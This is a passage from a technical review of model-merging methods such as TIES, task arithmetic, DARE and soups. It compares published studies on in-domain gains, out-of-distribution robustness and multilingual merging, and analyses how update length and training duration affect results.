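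Tests of this kind go back to the original TIES paper. In it, Yadav and colleagues (2023) merged seven experts tuned from the language model T5 on tasks such as question answering and paraphrase detection, then tested the merged models on six other multiple-choice datasets.

| Model | T5-Base (%) | T5-Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.1 | 27.6 |
| Soup | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 31.9 | 33.3 |
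| TIES | 35.3 | 40.4 |

TIES leads on both models, but the test is weak evidence of robustness. Random guessing would score about 35% on these six datasets. Both base models scored below that, and the TIES merge of T5-Base only matched it. About two fifths of the TIES gain on T5-Large came from WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The base model scored 28.1% on WiC, where guessing would score 50%, and TIES scored 59.4%. A score that far below chance probably means the model has a problem with the answer format, which training on other multiple-choice tasks can fix.

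On five of the six datasets, nearly every score is a multiple of 1/32, so Yadav and colleagues also seem to have used only 32 examples from each. If so, one more correct answer would raise a dataset's score by about three points, and chance could account for much of the difference between the methods.

### Retaining what the base model can already do

MergeBench (He et al.) tests retention directly. It uses eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, half of them already tuned to follow instructions. For each, it merges five experts trained from that model for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. The in-domain score is the merged model's result on each task as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over the five tasks. The general score is its result on six other benchmarks as a percentage of the base model's. The paper chose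 benchmarks on which the base models did well, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation from French to English.

| Method | In-domain (% of the experts) | General ability (% of the base model) |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, without data | 89.1 | 89.8 |
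| Localize-and-Stitch, with data | 89.7 | 87.8 |

Localize-and-Stitch keeps each expert's changes only in a selected part of the network and averages them where the selected parts overlap. One of its two versions uses no data and selects the largest changes. Both versions and TIES are on the frontier, and TIES beats the soup on both measures.

He and colleagues attribute good retention to small values of λ and to sparsity, meaning that a method changes only some of the weights. The evidence is better for λ. Task arithmetic, which usually needed a larger λ than the soup, scored 4.1 points higher than the soup in-domain and 2.7 points lower on general ability. The evidence for sparsity is mixed, because the soup came second of the nine methods on general ability without being sparse, and DARE, which is sparse, came second to last.

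The results also vary a lot between base models, which the averages don't show. On the four smaller models, TIES and the soup differed by at most 0.4 points in general ability. TIES leads overall because it was ahead by 2.4 and 3.4 points on the two large models without instruction tuning. On the two large instruction-tuned models, task arithmetic retained more than TIES, with 100.0% against 93.6% for Gemma and 91.9% against 83.9% for Llama.

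How He and colleagues trained the experts may matter more than the merging method. Without instruction tuning, soups of the smaller models retained 97% to 99% of the base models' general ability, but soups of the larger ones retained only 77% to 80%. The larger experts were trained with a learning rate five times as high, and those for mathematics also had a round of reinforcement learning. The published tables don't give the experts' own general ability, so it is unclear how much of the loss happened before merging.

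Tuning complicates the comparison further. He and colleagues tried 30 combinations of λ and sparsity for TIES and 10 values of λ for task arithmetic, while the soup had nothing to tune. They chose the settings using stand-in tasks, because most of the real ones had no validation data. The stand-in for mathematics was the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test that is also one of the six retention benchmarks. The stand-in for multilingual understanding was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of an English passage. Both partly measure how well a merged model keeps the base model's abilities, so the search may have favoured settings that change the base model less.

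*Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) tested merged image classifiers on 13 unfamiliar datasets. The base model averaged 67.8%, TIES 67.4%, task arithmetic 67.0% and PCB 66.6%. The individual experts averaged 65.6%, only 2.2 points below the base model, so there was little loss for even a careless merge to carry over.

### The same experts at several values of λ

Khan and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the method from the effect of λ. Their model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and picks one of several described options for a text such as a support ticket. They first fine-tuned it on general examples and used the result as the base model. They trained four experts on the same data plus one addition each: misleading option names, a set of labels for personnel requests, texts with injected instructions, or long texts padded with filler.

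They report how much of the experts' gains over the plain fine-tune each merge keeps, and the results of two OOD tests. One uses 156 tickets that mix languages, such as Hindi and English, and the other uses 800 questions from public benchmarks.

| Model | Gains kept (%) | Change in general accuracy (points) | Mixed-language tickets (%) | Public benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tune | 0 | 0 | 96.2 | 36.5 |
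| Soup (λ = 0.25) | 52 | +1.7 | 95.5 | 36.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 75 | +1.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 42 | −9.0 | 89.1 | 35.9 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 64 | +1.5 | 93.6 | 36.9 |
| TIES, λ = 1.5 | 76 | +1.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Joint fine-tuning, run 1 | 120 | +0.3 | 93.6 | 36.6 |
| Joint fine-tuning, run 2 | 116 | +0.9 | 95.5 | 37.6 |

At the usual settings, TIES keeps more of the gains than the soup, and both do better than the full sum. But task arithmetic at λ = 0.5 scores almost the same as TIES at λ = 1.5 on both in-domain measures, so TIES's advantage over the soup disappears once task arithmetic uses a better λ. Khan and colleagues chose these two settings using the test items, so both scores are probably a little too high.

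The differences are also noisy. The 95% intervals for the soup (38 to 64) and for TIES at λ = 1 (50 to 76) overlap. When Khan and colleagues replaced one expert with a copy trained from another random seed, the retained share of gains changed by up to 8 points for the soup and 23 for the full sum.

The OOD tests distinguish only the worst merges. On the mixed-language tickets, the soup got one more wrong than the plain fine-tune, TIES got four more, and the full sum got eleven more. The full sum's result is consistent with its loss of general accuracy, but the three-ticket difference between the soup and TIES could easily be chance. On the public benchmarks, Laya was close to chance even before fine-tuning, so these questions can't show whether merging preserves an ability.

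### DARE's rank depends on what follows it

DARE retained less than TIES in MergeBench, but Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *M-Loss*. They merged eight CLIP experts and tested them on five unfamiliar image datasets, where DARE averaged 60.3% and TIES 57.6%. TIES was slightly ahead on the experts' own tasks, with 72.4% to DARE's 71.6%.

The two studies tested different methods under the same name. He and colleagues thinned the task vectors at random and then added them, as in task arithmetic. Wang and colleagues used TIES, including its sign election, but replaced its first step, which keeps the largest entries, with random thinning. Their result therefore compares two ways of thinning within TIES, and random thinning did better on unfamiliar data.

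In Khan and colleagues' experiments, thinning alone did not correct an oversized update. With λ = 1 and half of the entries dropped, general accuracy fell by 9.6 points, about as much as for the full sum. With λ = 0.25, the result was the same as the soup's. DARE's results seem to depend mostly on the merging method and λ used after it.

### Joint fine-tuning

Joint fine-tuning specialises well in every study that includes it, but its robustness varies. In He and colleagues' study, jointly trained models did well in-domain but often lost general ability, as the joint model did in the Portuguese speech experiment. In Khan and colleagues' study, joint fine-tuning kept far more of the gains than any merge did and showed no clear loss on the OOD tests. The share it kept could exceed 100% because the joint model saw all the experts' additional data, some of which evidently helped with other skills.

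Khan and colleagues also matched the training more closely than the Portuguese study did. They trained the joint model and the experts at the same learning rates for four epochs, so the joint model took only about 1.6 times as many steps as an expert, compared with about 33 times in the Portuguese study. This supports the suspicion that some of the forgetting in that study came from heavy training rather than joint training itself, though 156 tickets are too few to rule out a modest loss.

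### Which differences could reverse the rank of TIES

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Experts per merge | Similarity of the experts | λ and tuning for TIES | Base model on the OOD test | TIES compared with other merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | 10 | Same task and language | Default settings | Weak on new domains, strong on English and many other languages | Behind the soup on every test, by most on other languages |
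| Chaves and colleagues | 3 or 5 in six of the eight datasets | Same classes, different kinds of image | λ = 1, no tuning | From 23% to 95% | Best where the base is weak, sixth of eight where it is strong |
| He and colleagues | 5 | Deliberately different skills | λ and sparsity tuned on stand-in tasks | Strong by design | Best general ability |
| Khan and colleagues | 4 | Mostly the same training data | Several values of λ, but only λ = 1 on the OOD tests | 96% on tickets, near chance on benchmarks | Between the soup and the full sum on tickets |
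| Yadav and colleagues | 7 | Different language tasks | Tuned and default versions, unspecified for this test | Worse than guessing | Best |

Tuning is the most likely cause, since it reversed the order of TIES and task arithmetic in the original TIES paper. When Yadav and colleagues merged the T5-Base experts with default settings, task arithmetic was more than three points ahead on the experts' own tasks. After they tuned both methods, TIES was 0.7 points ahead. The Portuguese study used the default settings, while MergeBench did not. But none of these studies reports how varying λ for TIES affects OOD performance, so the evidence that tuning is the cause comes from in-domain results.

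The number of experts could matter too, because TIES becomes less sparse as experts are added. If each expert keeps a share k of its changes and the kept changes fall on independent sets of weights, the share of weights that the merge changes is

1 − (1 − k)^T

where T is the number of experts. With k = 20%, three experts change 49% of the weights, five change 67% and ten change 89%. Similar experts would overlap more, which lowers these figures. Even so, the default recipe is a much weaker form of restraint with ten experts than with three.

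The strength of the base model explains only part of the pattern. TIES did badly on languages that Whisper already knew and fell below the base model on DomainNet. Yet in MergeBench the base models were strong on the retention tests, and TIES still came out ahead. A strong base model may hurt TIES only when λ is too large or there are many experts. The image experiments can't test this because they keep λ fixed.

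Similarity between experts better explains the in-domain results. Because the soup preserves shared changes well, TIES has less room to improve on it when the experts are alike. This could explain why the soup was slightly ahead of TIES on European Portuguese but well behind it on the seven T5 tasks, where the tuned TIES merge scored 76.9% and the soup 59.6%. Similarity doesn't explain why TIES damaged Whisper's other languages, because the left-out-domain experiments also merged closely related experts and TIES usually beat the base model in them.

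The Portuguese study and MergeBench disagree most clearly about TIES. They differ on all of these points and in the kind of model, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the disagreement.

The ranking of TSV-M above TIES has been more stable. TSV-M did better on all six Portuguese tests and matched TIES on average over the left-out image domains. Chaves and colleagues also merged eight experts for unrelated image tasks, and in in-domain tests TSV-M scored 83.7% and TIES 73.7%. MergeBench and the Laya study did not include TSV-M, so there is no comparable evidence on whether it retains a language model's general ability.

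## Does merging hold up on languages as well as it does on domains?

The ten Portuguese speech experts all output text in the same language. When experts output text in different languages, merging them can lose nearly everything they learned, although some such merges work well.

Studies of multilingual merging often mix two questions. One is coverage, which is whether the merged model works in every language its experts were fine-tuned on. This is an in-domain test. The other is retention, which is whether the model still works in languages none of the experts were fine-tuned on. This is an OOD test. Most of the evidence is about coverage.

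### Translating into and out of English

In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) tested coverage with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned eight copies, one for each direction of translation between English and each of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They trained each copy on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for three epochs. They then merged the four copies that translate into English and, separately, the four that translate from English.

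The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. Each score is an average over the four languages.

| Model | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.84 | 2.32 |
| Each expert on its own language | 32.63 | 18.22 |
| Joint fine-tuning on the same four tasks | 17.85 | 11.16 |
| Task arithmetic | 21.35 | 2.39 |
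| TIES | 22.08 | 0.25 |
| DARE | 21.96 | 0.52 |
| SCE | 22.13 | 3.61 |

Every merge about doubled the base model's score on translation into English and kept roughly two thirds of the experts' scores, which ranged from 28 to 38. The merges also beat joint fine-tuning, but Gain and colleagues did not search for good joint training settings, so a better-tuned joint model might close the gap.

In languages other than English, no merged model came close to the experts. SCE and task arithmetic scored slightly above the base model, while TIES and DARE produced almost nothing usable.

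TIES's score of 0.25 is odd. Gain and colleagues tried values of λ as low as 0.1 and kept the setting that did best on validation data, and a λ that small should leave the model close to the base model's 2.32. Task arithmetic's 2.39 looks like the result of choosing a small λ. One possible cause of the TIES score is *mergekit*'s "normalize" option, which could have cancelled out the changes in λ. The exact score is therefore weak evidence against TIES, but all four methods failed, which strongly suggests that these experts are hard to merge.

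Merging can fail even with only two experts. Gain and colleagues merged each into-English expert with the expert for the opposite direction. The resulting models still averaged 22 to 24 BLEU into English, but task arithmetic averaged only 2.7 out of English, and TIES 0.8.

### What differs inside the experts

The language experts use largely the same neurons in their middle and upper layers. Gain and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active while the experts processed a text, and found that the experts' activity patterns in these layers typically had a cosine similarity above 0.98. This is evidence against the idea that each language ends up with its own neurons and that merging mixes them up.

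They then compared the experts' internal representations using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is close to 1 when two models agree on which inputs resemble each other. In the last of the 36 layers, the average similarity between experts depended on the language the text was in:

| Experts | While reading the source text | While writing the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 0.43 to 0.62 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
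| Out of English | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

The experts behaved similarly when the text was English and differently when it was in four different languages. Merging still worked when they differed on the input side, but not when they differed on the output side. Gain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes each expert's upper layers, which produce the target language, so differently that merging averages incompatible representations.

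This is plausible, but the measurements alone can't establish it. The last layer's output determines the next word, so experts that write different languages have to differ there, whether or not that difference causes the merge to fail.

### Restoring the last layers

To test the explanation, Gain and colleagues replaced the final layers of the SCE merge with those of the expert for the target language. They compared this with replacing five layers chosen at random from the rest of the network.

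| Layers restored | Average BLEU out of English |
|---|---|
| None | 3.61 |
| Last one | 4.23 |
| Last three | 6.22 |
| Last five | 7.20 |
| Five random earlier layers | 4.20 |
| All (the expert itself) | 18.22 |

Restoring the last five layers gained 3.6 points, while restoring five random layers gained 0.6. Task arithmetic showed the same pattern. The late layers therefore matter more than the others, as the explanation predicts.

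But restoring the last five layers recovered only a quarter of the gap between the merge and the experts. The experts were least similar in the final layer. In the layer just before it, their similarity while writing was still 0.69 to 0.89. If the mismatch in the final layer were the main problem, restoring that layer alone should have helped much more, but it gained no more than restoring five random layers.

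A restored layer receives its input from merged layers, which may no longer produce the input it needs, so the test could understate the final layer's importance. The random layers are also an imperfect control because they are scattered through the network. Five neighbouring layers from the middle would be a fairer comparison. For now, the test supports the claim that late layers are especially sensitive, but leaves most of the damage unexplained.

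### Did the experts stop following the instruction?

A simpler explanation is that the out-of-English experts were probably writing their own language whatever the prompt asked for. When it asked for one of the other three languages, every expert scored below 1 on both BLEU and chrF, a similar measure that counts matching strings of characters. The base model scored 16 to 28 on chrF. The four languages use different scripts, so text in the wrong language would score close to zero even on chrF.

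A second set of experts fits this explanation. Gain and colleagues also trained experts to translate from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian. The German expert scored 21 on chrF when asked for French, which shares German's alphabet, but below 1 when asked for Arabic or Ukrainian.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) describes how fine-tuning without any merging can cause this. If German text always comes with an English translation in the training data, the model learns to produce English from German input, which can override a request for Czech. Each out-of-English expert was trained on English paired with only one language, so it did not need to use the instruction during training.

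Merging four such experts combines four conflicting associations. The into-English experts all learned to write English, so they don't conflict. Joint fine-tuning pairs English with all four languages, which forces the model to use the instruction, and it did far better than merging at translating out of English. This explanation is compatible with the one about late layers, because the conflict may well be there. Checking which language the merged models wrote would show how much of the failure the conflict explains.

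The amount of fine-tuning probably matters too. Liu and Niehues found little forgetting after training on 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Forgetting became noticeable at 120,000, especially for target languages missing from the fine-tuning data, and severe at 1.2 million. The Indian-language experts trained on four to eight times that much.

Liu and Niehues found that low-rank adapters gave no clear protection against forgetting. In experiments by Gain and colleagues, adapters nearly matched full fine-tuning on each Indian language but averaged below 0.1 BLEU after merging.

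The merges into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian did not collapse. The base model averaged 19.4 BLEU, the experts 24.8 on their own languages, and the merges between 16.3 (TIES) and 20.9 (SCE). Gain and colleagues attribute the milder damage to the base model's better command of these languages. But the experts also trained on at most a million sentence pairs each, so they may have forgotten less. Still, the best merge kept only 27% of the experts' average gain, while joint fine-tuning kept all of it.

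### Transcribing five languages

Multilingual speech recognition tests whether experts that write different languages can merge well, because a transcript is in the language of the speech. In *Low-Rank and Sparse Model Merging for Multi-Lingual Speech Recognition and Translation*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried merging such experts, using the small version of Whisper (244 million parameters). They fine-tuned experts for Catalan, German, Spanish, French and Italian on five hours of speech each. One set of experts transcribed the speech, and another translated it into English.

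LoRS-Merging first prunes each expert's change to a weight matrix, keeping the strongest 1% to 5% of the directions from its SVD and adding back the largest 10% to 60% of the entries in what remains. It then combines the pruned task vectors using task arithmetic.

| Model | Transcription, WER (lower is better) | Translation into English, BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.88 | 25.48 |
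| Each expert on its own language | 19.05 | 26.18 |
| Joint fine-tuning on the five languages | 19.69 | 25.72 |
| Soup | 19.55 | 25.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.23 | 25.88 |
| LoRS-Merging | 18.85 | 26.08 |

Merging worked about as well for transcription, which had five output languages, as for translation, which had one. LoRS-Merging beat the transcription experts on average. Some of that gain may come from its pruning rather than from merging, because pruning single experts in the same ways also improved them.

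The merges combined only small changes to a model that could already transcribe all five languages, though. The experts improved on the base model by only 0.8 points of WER on average, and the German one was no better than the base model. Zhao and colleagues chose a λ of 0.15 for task arithmetic, smaller than the 0.2 that would give a soup. Accuracy fell as they merged more languages, and the gap between merges and experts widened as each expert trained on more data.

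The paper's headline result, a 10% relative reduction in WER compared with joint training, comes from merging tasks rather than languages. The best system merged two models, one trained jointly on transcription in all five languages and the other trained jointly on translation. Its WER was 17.82, against 19.86 for joint training on everything. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained one model per language on both tasks and merged the five, WER was 19.23, a reduction of about 3%.

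The joint transcription model was also trained at ten times the learning rate of the Catalan and French experts, and about 180 times that of the German one. This might explain why its WER on German was 21.8, worse than the base model's 19.6. As in the Portuguese study, the comparison with joint fine-tuning depends partly on how intensively each model was trained.

A shared output language therefore predicts successful merging much better than a shared input language does. The out-of-English experts shared their input language and represented it almost identically, yet merging them failed. But experts that write in different languages can still merge well if the base model already writes in those languages and fine-tuning changes it only slightly.

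### Borrowing from a related language

Some merges aim to improve one language with the help of another. Rafkin, DeGenaro and Yang (2026), in *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR*, fine-tuned Whisper for languages with little recorded speech, then added a scaled task vector from one or more related "support" languages:

merged model = target-language expert + λ × support-language task vector

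For Puno Quechua, for example, the support vector came from training on 13 other Quechuan languages.

With Whisper's smallest version, adding the support vector lowered WER for all 23 languages tested, by 3.5% on average and up to 9.9%. Rafkin and colleagues chose λ for each language on the same development data they used to report results, so these gains are probably a little too high. Because the search allowed λ to be close to zero, the method had little chance of doing worse than the expert alone. The best λ was always below 0.5.

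Support languages whose text shared more tokens (words and word fragments) with the target language tended to help more. The correlation was moderate (0.52), and the rank correlation was weaker and not clearly significant. This makes sense if the support vector mostly adds knowledge of similar sounds and spellings. With adapters on the largest Whisper model, token overlap did not predict the gains, which were largest when the target expert started out poor.

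According to Rafkin and colleagues, Nagasawa and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on only four target languages, all of which had appeared briefly in Whisper's pretraining. Most of the 23 languages in the newer study had not, so it shows that the approach extends to languages absent from pretraining. It doesn't show what the merged models lose on other languages, because it tests each one only on its target language.

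### New combinations of task and language

Merging can also be used to perform a task in a language that has no training data for that task. Experts have been trained on both the task and the language, but never on the two together, so this tests neither coverage nor retention. Parović, Vulić and Korhonen (2024) were early to use task arithmetic for this with fully fine-tuned models, and reported strong results in high-resource and low-resource languages.

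Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*. They fine-tuned the multilingual language model mT5 on five tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, each in a different language. They merged the fine-tuned models with eight methods and tested the merged models on new pairings of those tasks and languages. Most did worse than the base model. The methods that scored highest on the original pairings tended to score lowest on the new ones.

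In the same study, Tam and colleagues ran a parallel test on image domains. They trained 24 CLIP experts, each on one category of object in one style, such as sketches of fruit, and tested the merged models on the same categories in other styles. In this test, methods that did better on the pairings used in training also tended to do better on the new ones.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between languages and domains, and it suggests that languages are harder. Tam and colleagues point out that a model that can classify drawings can probably classify clip art, but there is no reason to expect a model trained on English text to write Arabic. The two tests also differ in other ways, since the image models only had to choose a label, while some of the language tasks required writing. The image test also merged many more experts, and across the paper's experiments, merging more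 experts generally improved performance on new pairings, up to about ten experts.

Later work had some success by combining layers from different experts instead of averaging the experts. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, fine-tuned one expert on English mathematics problems and another on general instructions in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. Their merged model took its first six or eight layers and its last two or four from the language expert, and the rest from the mathematics expert. Earlier research had found that the outer layers mainly handle language and the middle ones mathematical reasoning.

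Across four models and the three languages, average accuracy on mathematics problems in the target language was:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0 |
| Mathematics expert | 19.6 |
| Language expert | 20.3 |
| Joint fine-tuning on both datasets | 20.4 |
| Merge by swapping layers | 21.5 |

Swapping layers did best, but the gain was small, and accuracy remained far below the roughly 80% that the mathematics experts reached in English. As in the layer-restoring test in translation, it helped to take the final layers intact from the right language expert.

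### Languages outside the merge

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) measured retention directly, which few studies have done. To make each language expert, they continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, along with a little English. They then averaged each expert with the version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, and also merged all four experts into one instruction-following model. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on multiple-choice tests.

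| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 49.3 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| Merged with the Basque expert | 58.4 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 67.9 |
| Merged with the Galician expert | 47.6 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 68.2 |
| Merged with the Catalan expert | 48.3 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Merged with the Spanish expert | 40.5 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 68.9 |
| Merged with all four experts | 51.7 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 68.5 |
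| Joint training on Basque text and instructions | 61.8 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

With one exception, merging a single language expert changed scores in the other three languages by less than two points. Joint training scored 3.4 points higher than merging on Basque, but it lost 2.0 to 3.8 points in the other three languages, where the Basque merge lost at most one point. The same trade-off between specialisation and robustness appears with domains.

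The exception is Basque, which fell by 8.8 points in the merge with the Spanish expert. The merged model scored lower on Basque than both of its parents, the Spanish expert (45.5) and the instruction-tuned model (49.3). With Qwen3 8B, merging with the Galician, Catalan or Spanish expert also lowered Basque by 3 to 5 points, to below both parents. Merging can therefore damage an outside language even when neither parent has lost much ability in it. Basque might be more vulnerable because it was the weakest of the four languages before merging, or because it is unrelated to the other three.

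In the larger Qwen3 14B, every merge improved scores in all the languages it did not include, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. The original pretrained model scored higher than the instruction-tuned version in all four languages, so averaging with a model closer to the original may have undone some damage from instruction tuning rather than transferred knowledge between languages.

The four-language merge of Llama produced gains in every language, but smaller ones than merging with a single language expert. It improved Basque by 2.4 points, compared with 9.1 for the merge with the Basque expert alone. It also improved translation into the four languages on average, so merging experts in different languages did not cause the collapse seen in the Indian-language experiments. Unlike the experts in those experiments, these had learned from ordinary text rather than from millions of examples of a single translation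 direction. However, the share of instructions that Llama followed in the four languages fell from 40–64% to 34–52%.

The evidence is much thinner on retention than on coverage. Valero and colleagues tested only four Iberian languages and English, and three of the four are close relatives. The Portuguese speech study tested many more languages, but all its experts were trained on one language. Gain and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues merged experts in several languages, but neither study tested the merges on any others. The translation benchmark that Gain and colleagues used includes many languages besides the eight they tested, so it would be easy to run their published experts and merges on more of those languages and measure how much the experts lose and how much more the merge removes.

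## How much of the difference is explained by distance from the base model?

The simplest explanation for the trade-off is distance from the base model. A larger merged update contains more of what the experts learned, which improves performance on their domains, but it also disturbs more of what the base model could already do. On this view, soups and Model Stock stay robust because they stay close to the base model, while TIES loses robustness because it moves too far from it.

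Distance from the base model explains a good deal of the difference, including the collapse of summed task vectors on image domains and probably much of the damage TIES did to Whisper's other languages. It doesn't explain why TSV-M did so much less damage than TIES, since TSV-M probably moved the model at least as far from the base.

### The length of a merged update

Suppose T task vectors all have length s, and every pair has cosine similarity ρ. The squared length of their sum has one term of s² for each vector and one of ρs² for each of the T(T − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by T² and taking the square root gives the length of the average:

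length of the average = s × √(1/T + (1 − 1/T)ρ)

The sum is T times as long. For ten experts:

| Cosine between experts (ρ) | Soup | Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32s | 1.3s | 3.2s |
| 0.1 | 0.44s | 1.7s | 4.4s |
| 0.5 | 0.74s | 3.0s | 7.4s |

The more alike the experts are, the further the sum of their task vectors overshoots. This fits the collapse of summed task vectors on image domains, where all the experts in a merge had learned the same classes. Measuring the cosine similarity between those experts' task vectors would test this explanation better.

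When the task vectors are nearly at right angles, their average is so short that λ hardly matters. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic performed about equally well for every λ from 0.1 to 1.9 when the software divided the sum by the total of the experts' weights. Performance dropped clearly only at extreme values such as λ = 10. The updates in the 0.1 to 1.9 range were all short, so the result doesn't show that the method tolerates long ones.

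The merging method in *CORAM* (2026) measures how much averaging shortens the update, then lengthens it to compensate. When N task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their average must be multiplied by √N to restore that length. The best setting made the update about 1.15 times as long as a typical task vector when the experts' task vectors had similar lengths, and about half as long when their lengths were very uneven. If this holds more widely, the update in a soup of ten experts is usually too short for the best in-domain accuracy, and the full sum of their task vectors is much too long.

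Real task vectors can differ a lot in length. In *DisTaC* (2025), two training settings produced task vectors whose lengths differed by a factor of five to seven, and including a single long one lowered the accuracy of every merging method, by up to 14%. If one of eight task vectors is six times as long as the rest and all are at right angles to each other, it accounts for 84% of the sum's squared length, and the merged model mostly copies that expert. Smaller differences seem to matter much less. *Task Alignment* (2026) shortened every task vector to match the shortest in each layer before averaging, and the normalised score changed only from 0.877 to 0.878.

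### Each test has its own best length

Suppose we fix the direction of the update and vary only λ. Near the base model, a second-order expansion approximates the loss on any one test set:

loss(λ) ≈ loss(0) − aλ + ½bλ²

Here a is how steeply the loss falls at first as the weights move in that direction, and b is how sharply the loss curves upwards. If b is positive, the loss is lowest at λ = a/b. The values of a and b differ between test sets, so the best λ does too.

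Take an in-domain loss of 1 − 1.6λ + 0.8λ², which is lowest at λ = 1, and an OOD loss of 1 − 0.4λ + 0.5λ², which is lowest at λ = 0.4:

| λ | In-domain loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.42 |

Up to λ = 0.4, a longer update improves both in-domain and OOD performance. Specialisation and robustness conflict only between 0.4 and 1, where a longer update improves in-domain performance but reduces OOD performance. Beyond 1, it reduces both.

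The best λ for an OOD test depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model is already about as good as it can be at a language, a is close to zero and almost any movement away from the base model hurts. On a new domain that resembles the training domains, the best λ may be as large as the in-domain one. That would explain why the stronger merges of Portuguese experts helped on new European Portuguese domains but hurt on other languages.

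Khan and colleagues merged the same four experts at several values of λ, which allows a rough check. A parabola that starts at zero at the base model and passes through the measured values at λ = 0.25 and 0.5 predicts that the merge at λ = 1 keeps 34% of the experts' gains. The measured share was 42%. The same calculation for general accuracy predicts a drop of 7 points, and the measured drop was 9. The parabolas peak at λ = 0.57 for the gains and 0.31 for general accuracy. The agreement may be partly luck, because these are noisy accuracies rather than losses, and both are in-domain measures.

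In the table of losses, λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.4 give the same in-domain loss but very different OOD losses. Something similar may have happened in the results of Carvalho and colleagues, where TIES and the soup had in-domain errors only 0.3 points apart but TIES did far worse on other languages. The soup may stop short of the length that is best in-domain, while TIES goes past it.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each task vector has length s, its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and TIES keeps the top 20% of them at λ = 1. With ten experts, the TIES update is about 1.7s long and the soup's is 0.32s, so TIES moves more than five times as far from the base model. With three experts, it moves only about twice as far (1.25s against 0.58s). This could be one reason TIES did better relative to the soup in studies that merged fewer experts. Real task vectors are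 less regular, so these ratios are only a guide.

### Longer training also adds distance

Training an expert for longer usually moves it further from the base model. If only distance mattered, longer training should improve soups, because their updates tend to be too short, and make TIES worse, at least when its λ is fixed.

Kozodoi and colleagues found the opposite. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 language models of three sizes (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters) into experts on five domains. For each expert, they took the training step with the lowest validation loss as the optimum and saved checkpoints at 0.25 to 5 times that many steps. Plain averaging did best with checkpoints from 0.25 to 0.75 times the optimum, and by 5 times it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES did best with over-trained experts, at 1.5 to 3 times the optimum for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest.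 Its best scores were 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than its scores with experts stopped at the optimum.

Their explanation uses the same decomposition of error as DiWA. They hypothesise that longer training lowers the experts' bias but raises their variance, and that trimming and sign election then remove much of that variance, while a plain average keeps more of it.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that over-training the experts harms TIES too. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks and the language model T5 on seven text tasks, for up to 2,048 steps. With full fine-tuning of T5, every merging method except averaging did best at 256 steps. By 2,048 steps, the experts' accuracy had risen by 3.7 points, but TIES had lost 4.5 points, task arithmetic 3.7 and TSV-M 2.4. Averaging improved until 1,024 steps and then held steady, as the distance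 explanation predicts, but it was still the weakest method.

The losses in the other methods are harder to attribute to distance. Horoi and colleagues retuned λ for each training length, which could have shortened any update that had become too long. Merged accuracy still fell, which suggests longer training had made the direction of the update worse.

They attribute this to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for more than half of the loss, so later training mostly fitted unusual examples. They measured memorisation by comparing a model's confidence on an example when the training set included it and when it didn't. For hard examples, the difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed near zero. Conflicts between the task vectors also increased. The hardest 30% of examples made up over half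 of those that an expert had classified correctly but the merged model got wrong. However, leaving hard examples out of training made the merged models worse.

Horoi and colleagues stopped training each T5 expert soon after its validation accuracy levelled off, after 269 steps on average. Merging these experts with TIES gave a score of 77.0%, compared with 72.2% when the experts were trained for 2,048 steps. The early-stopped experts were slightly less accurate individually.

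### Why the two training studies disagree

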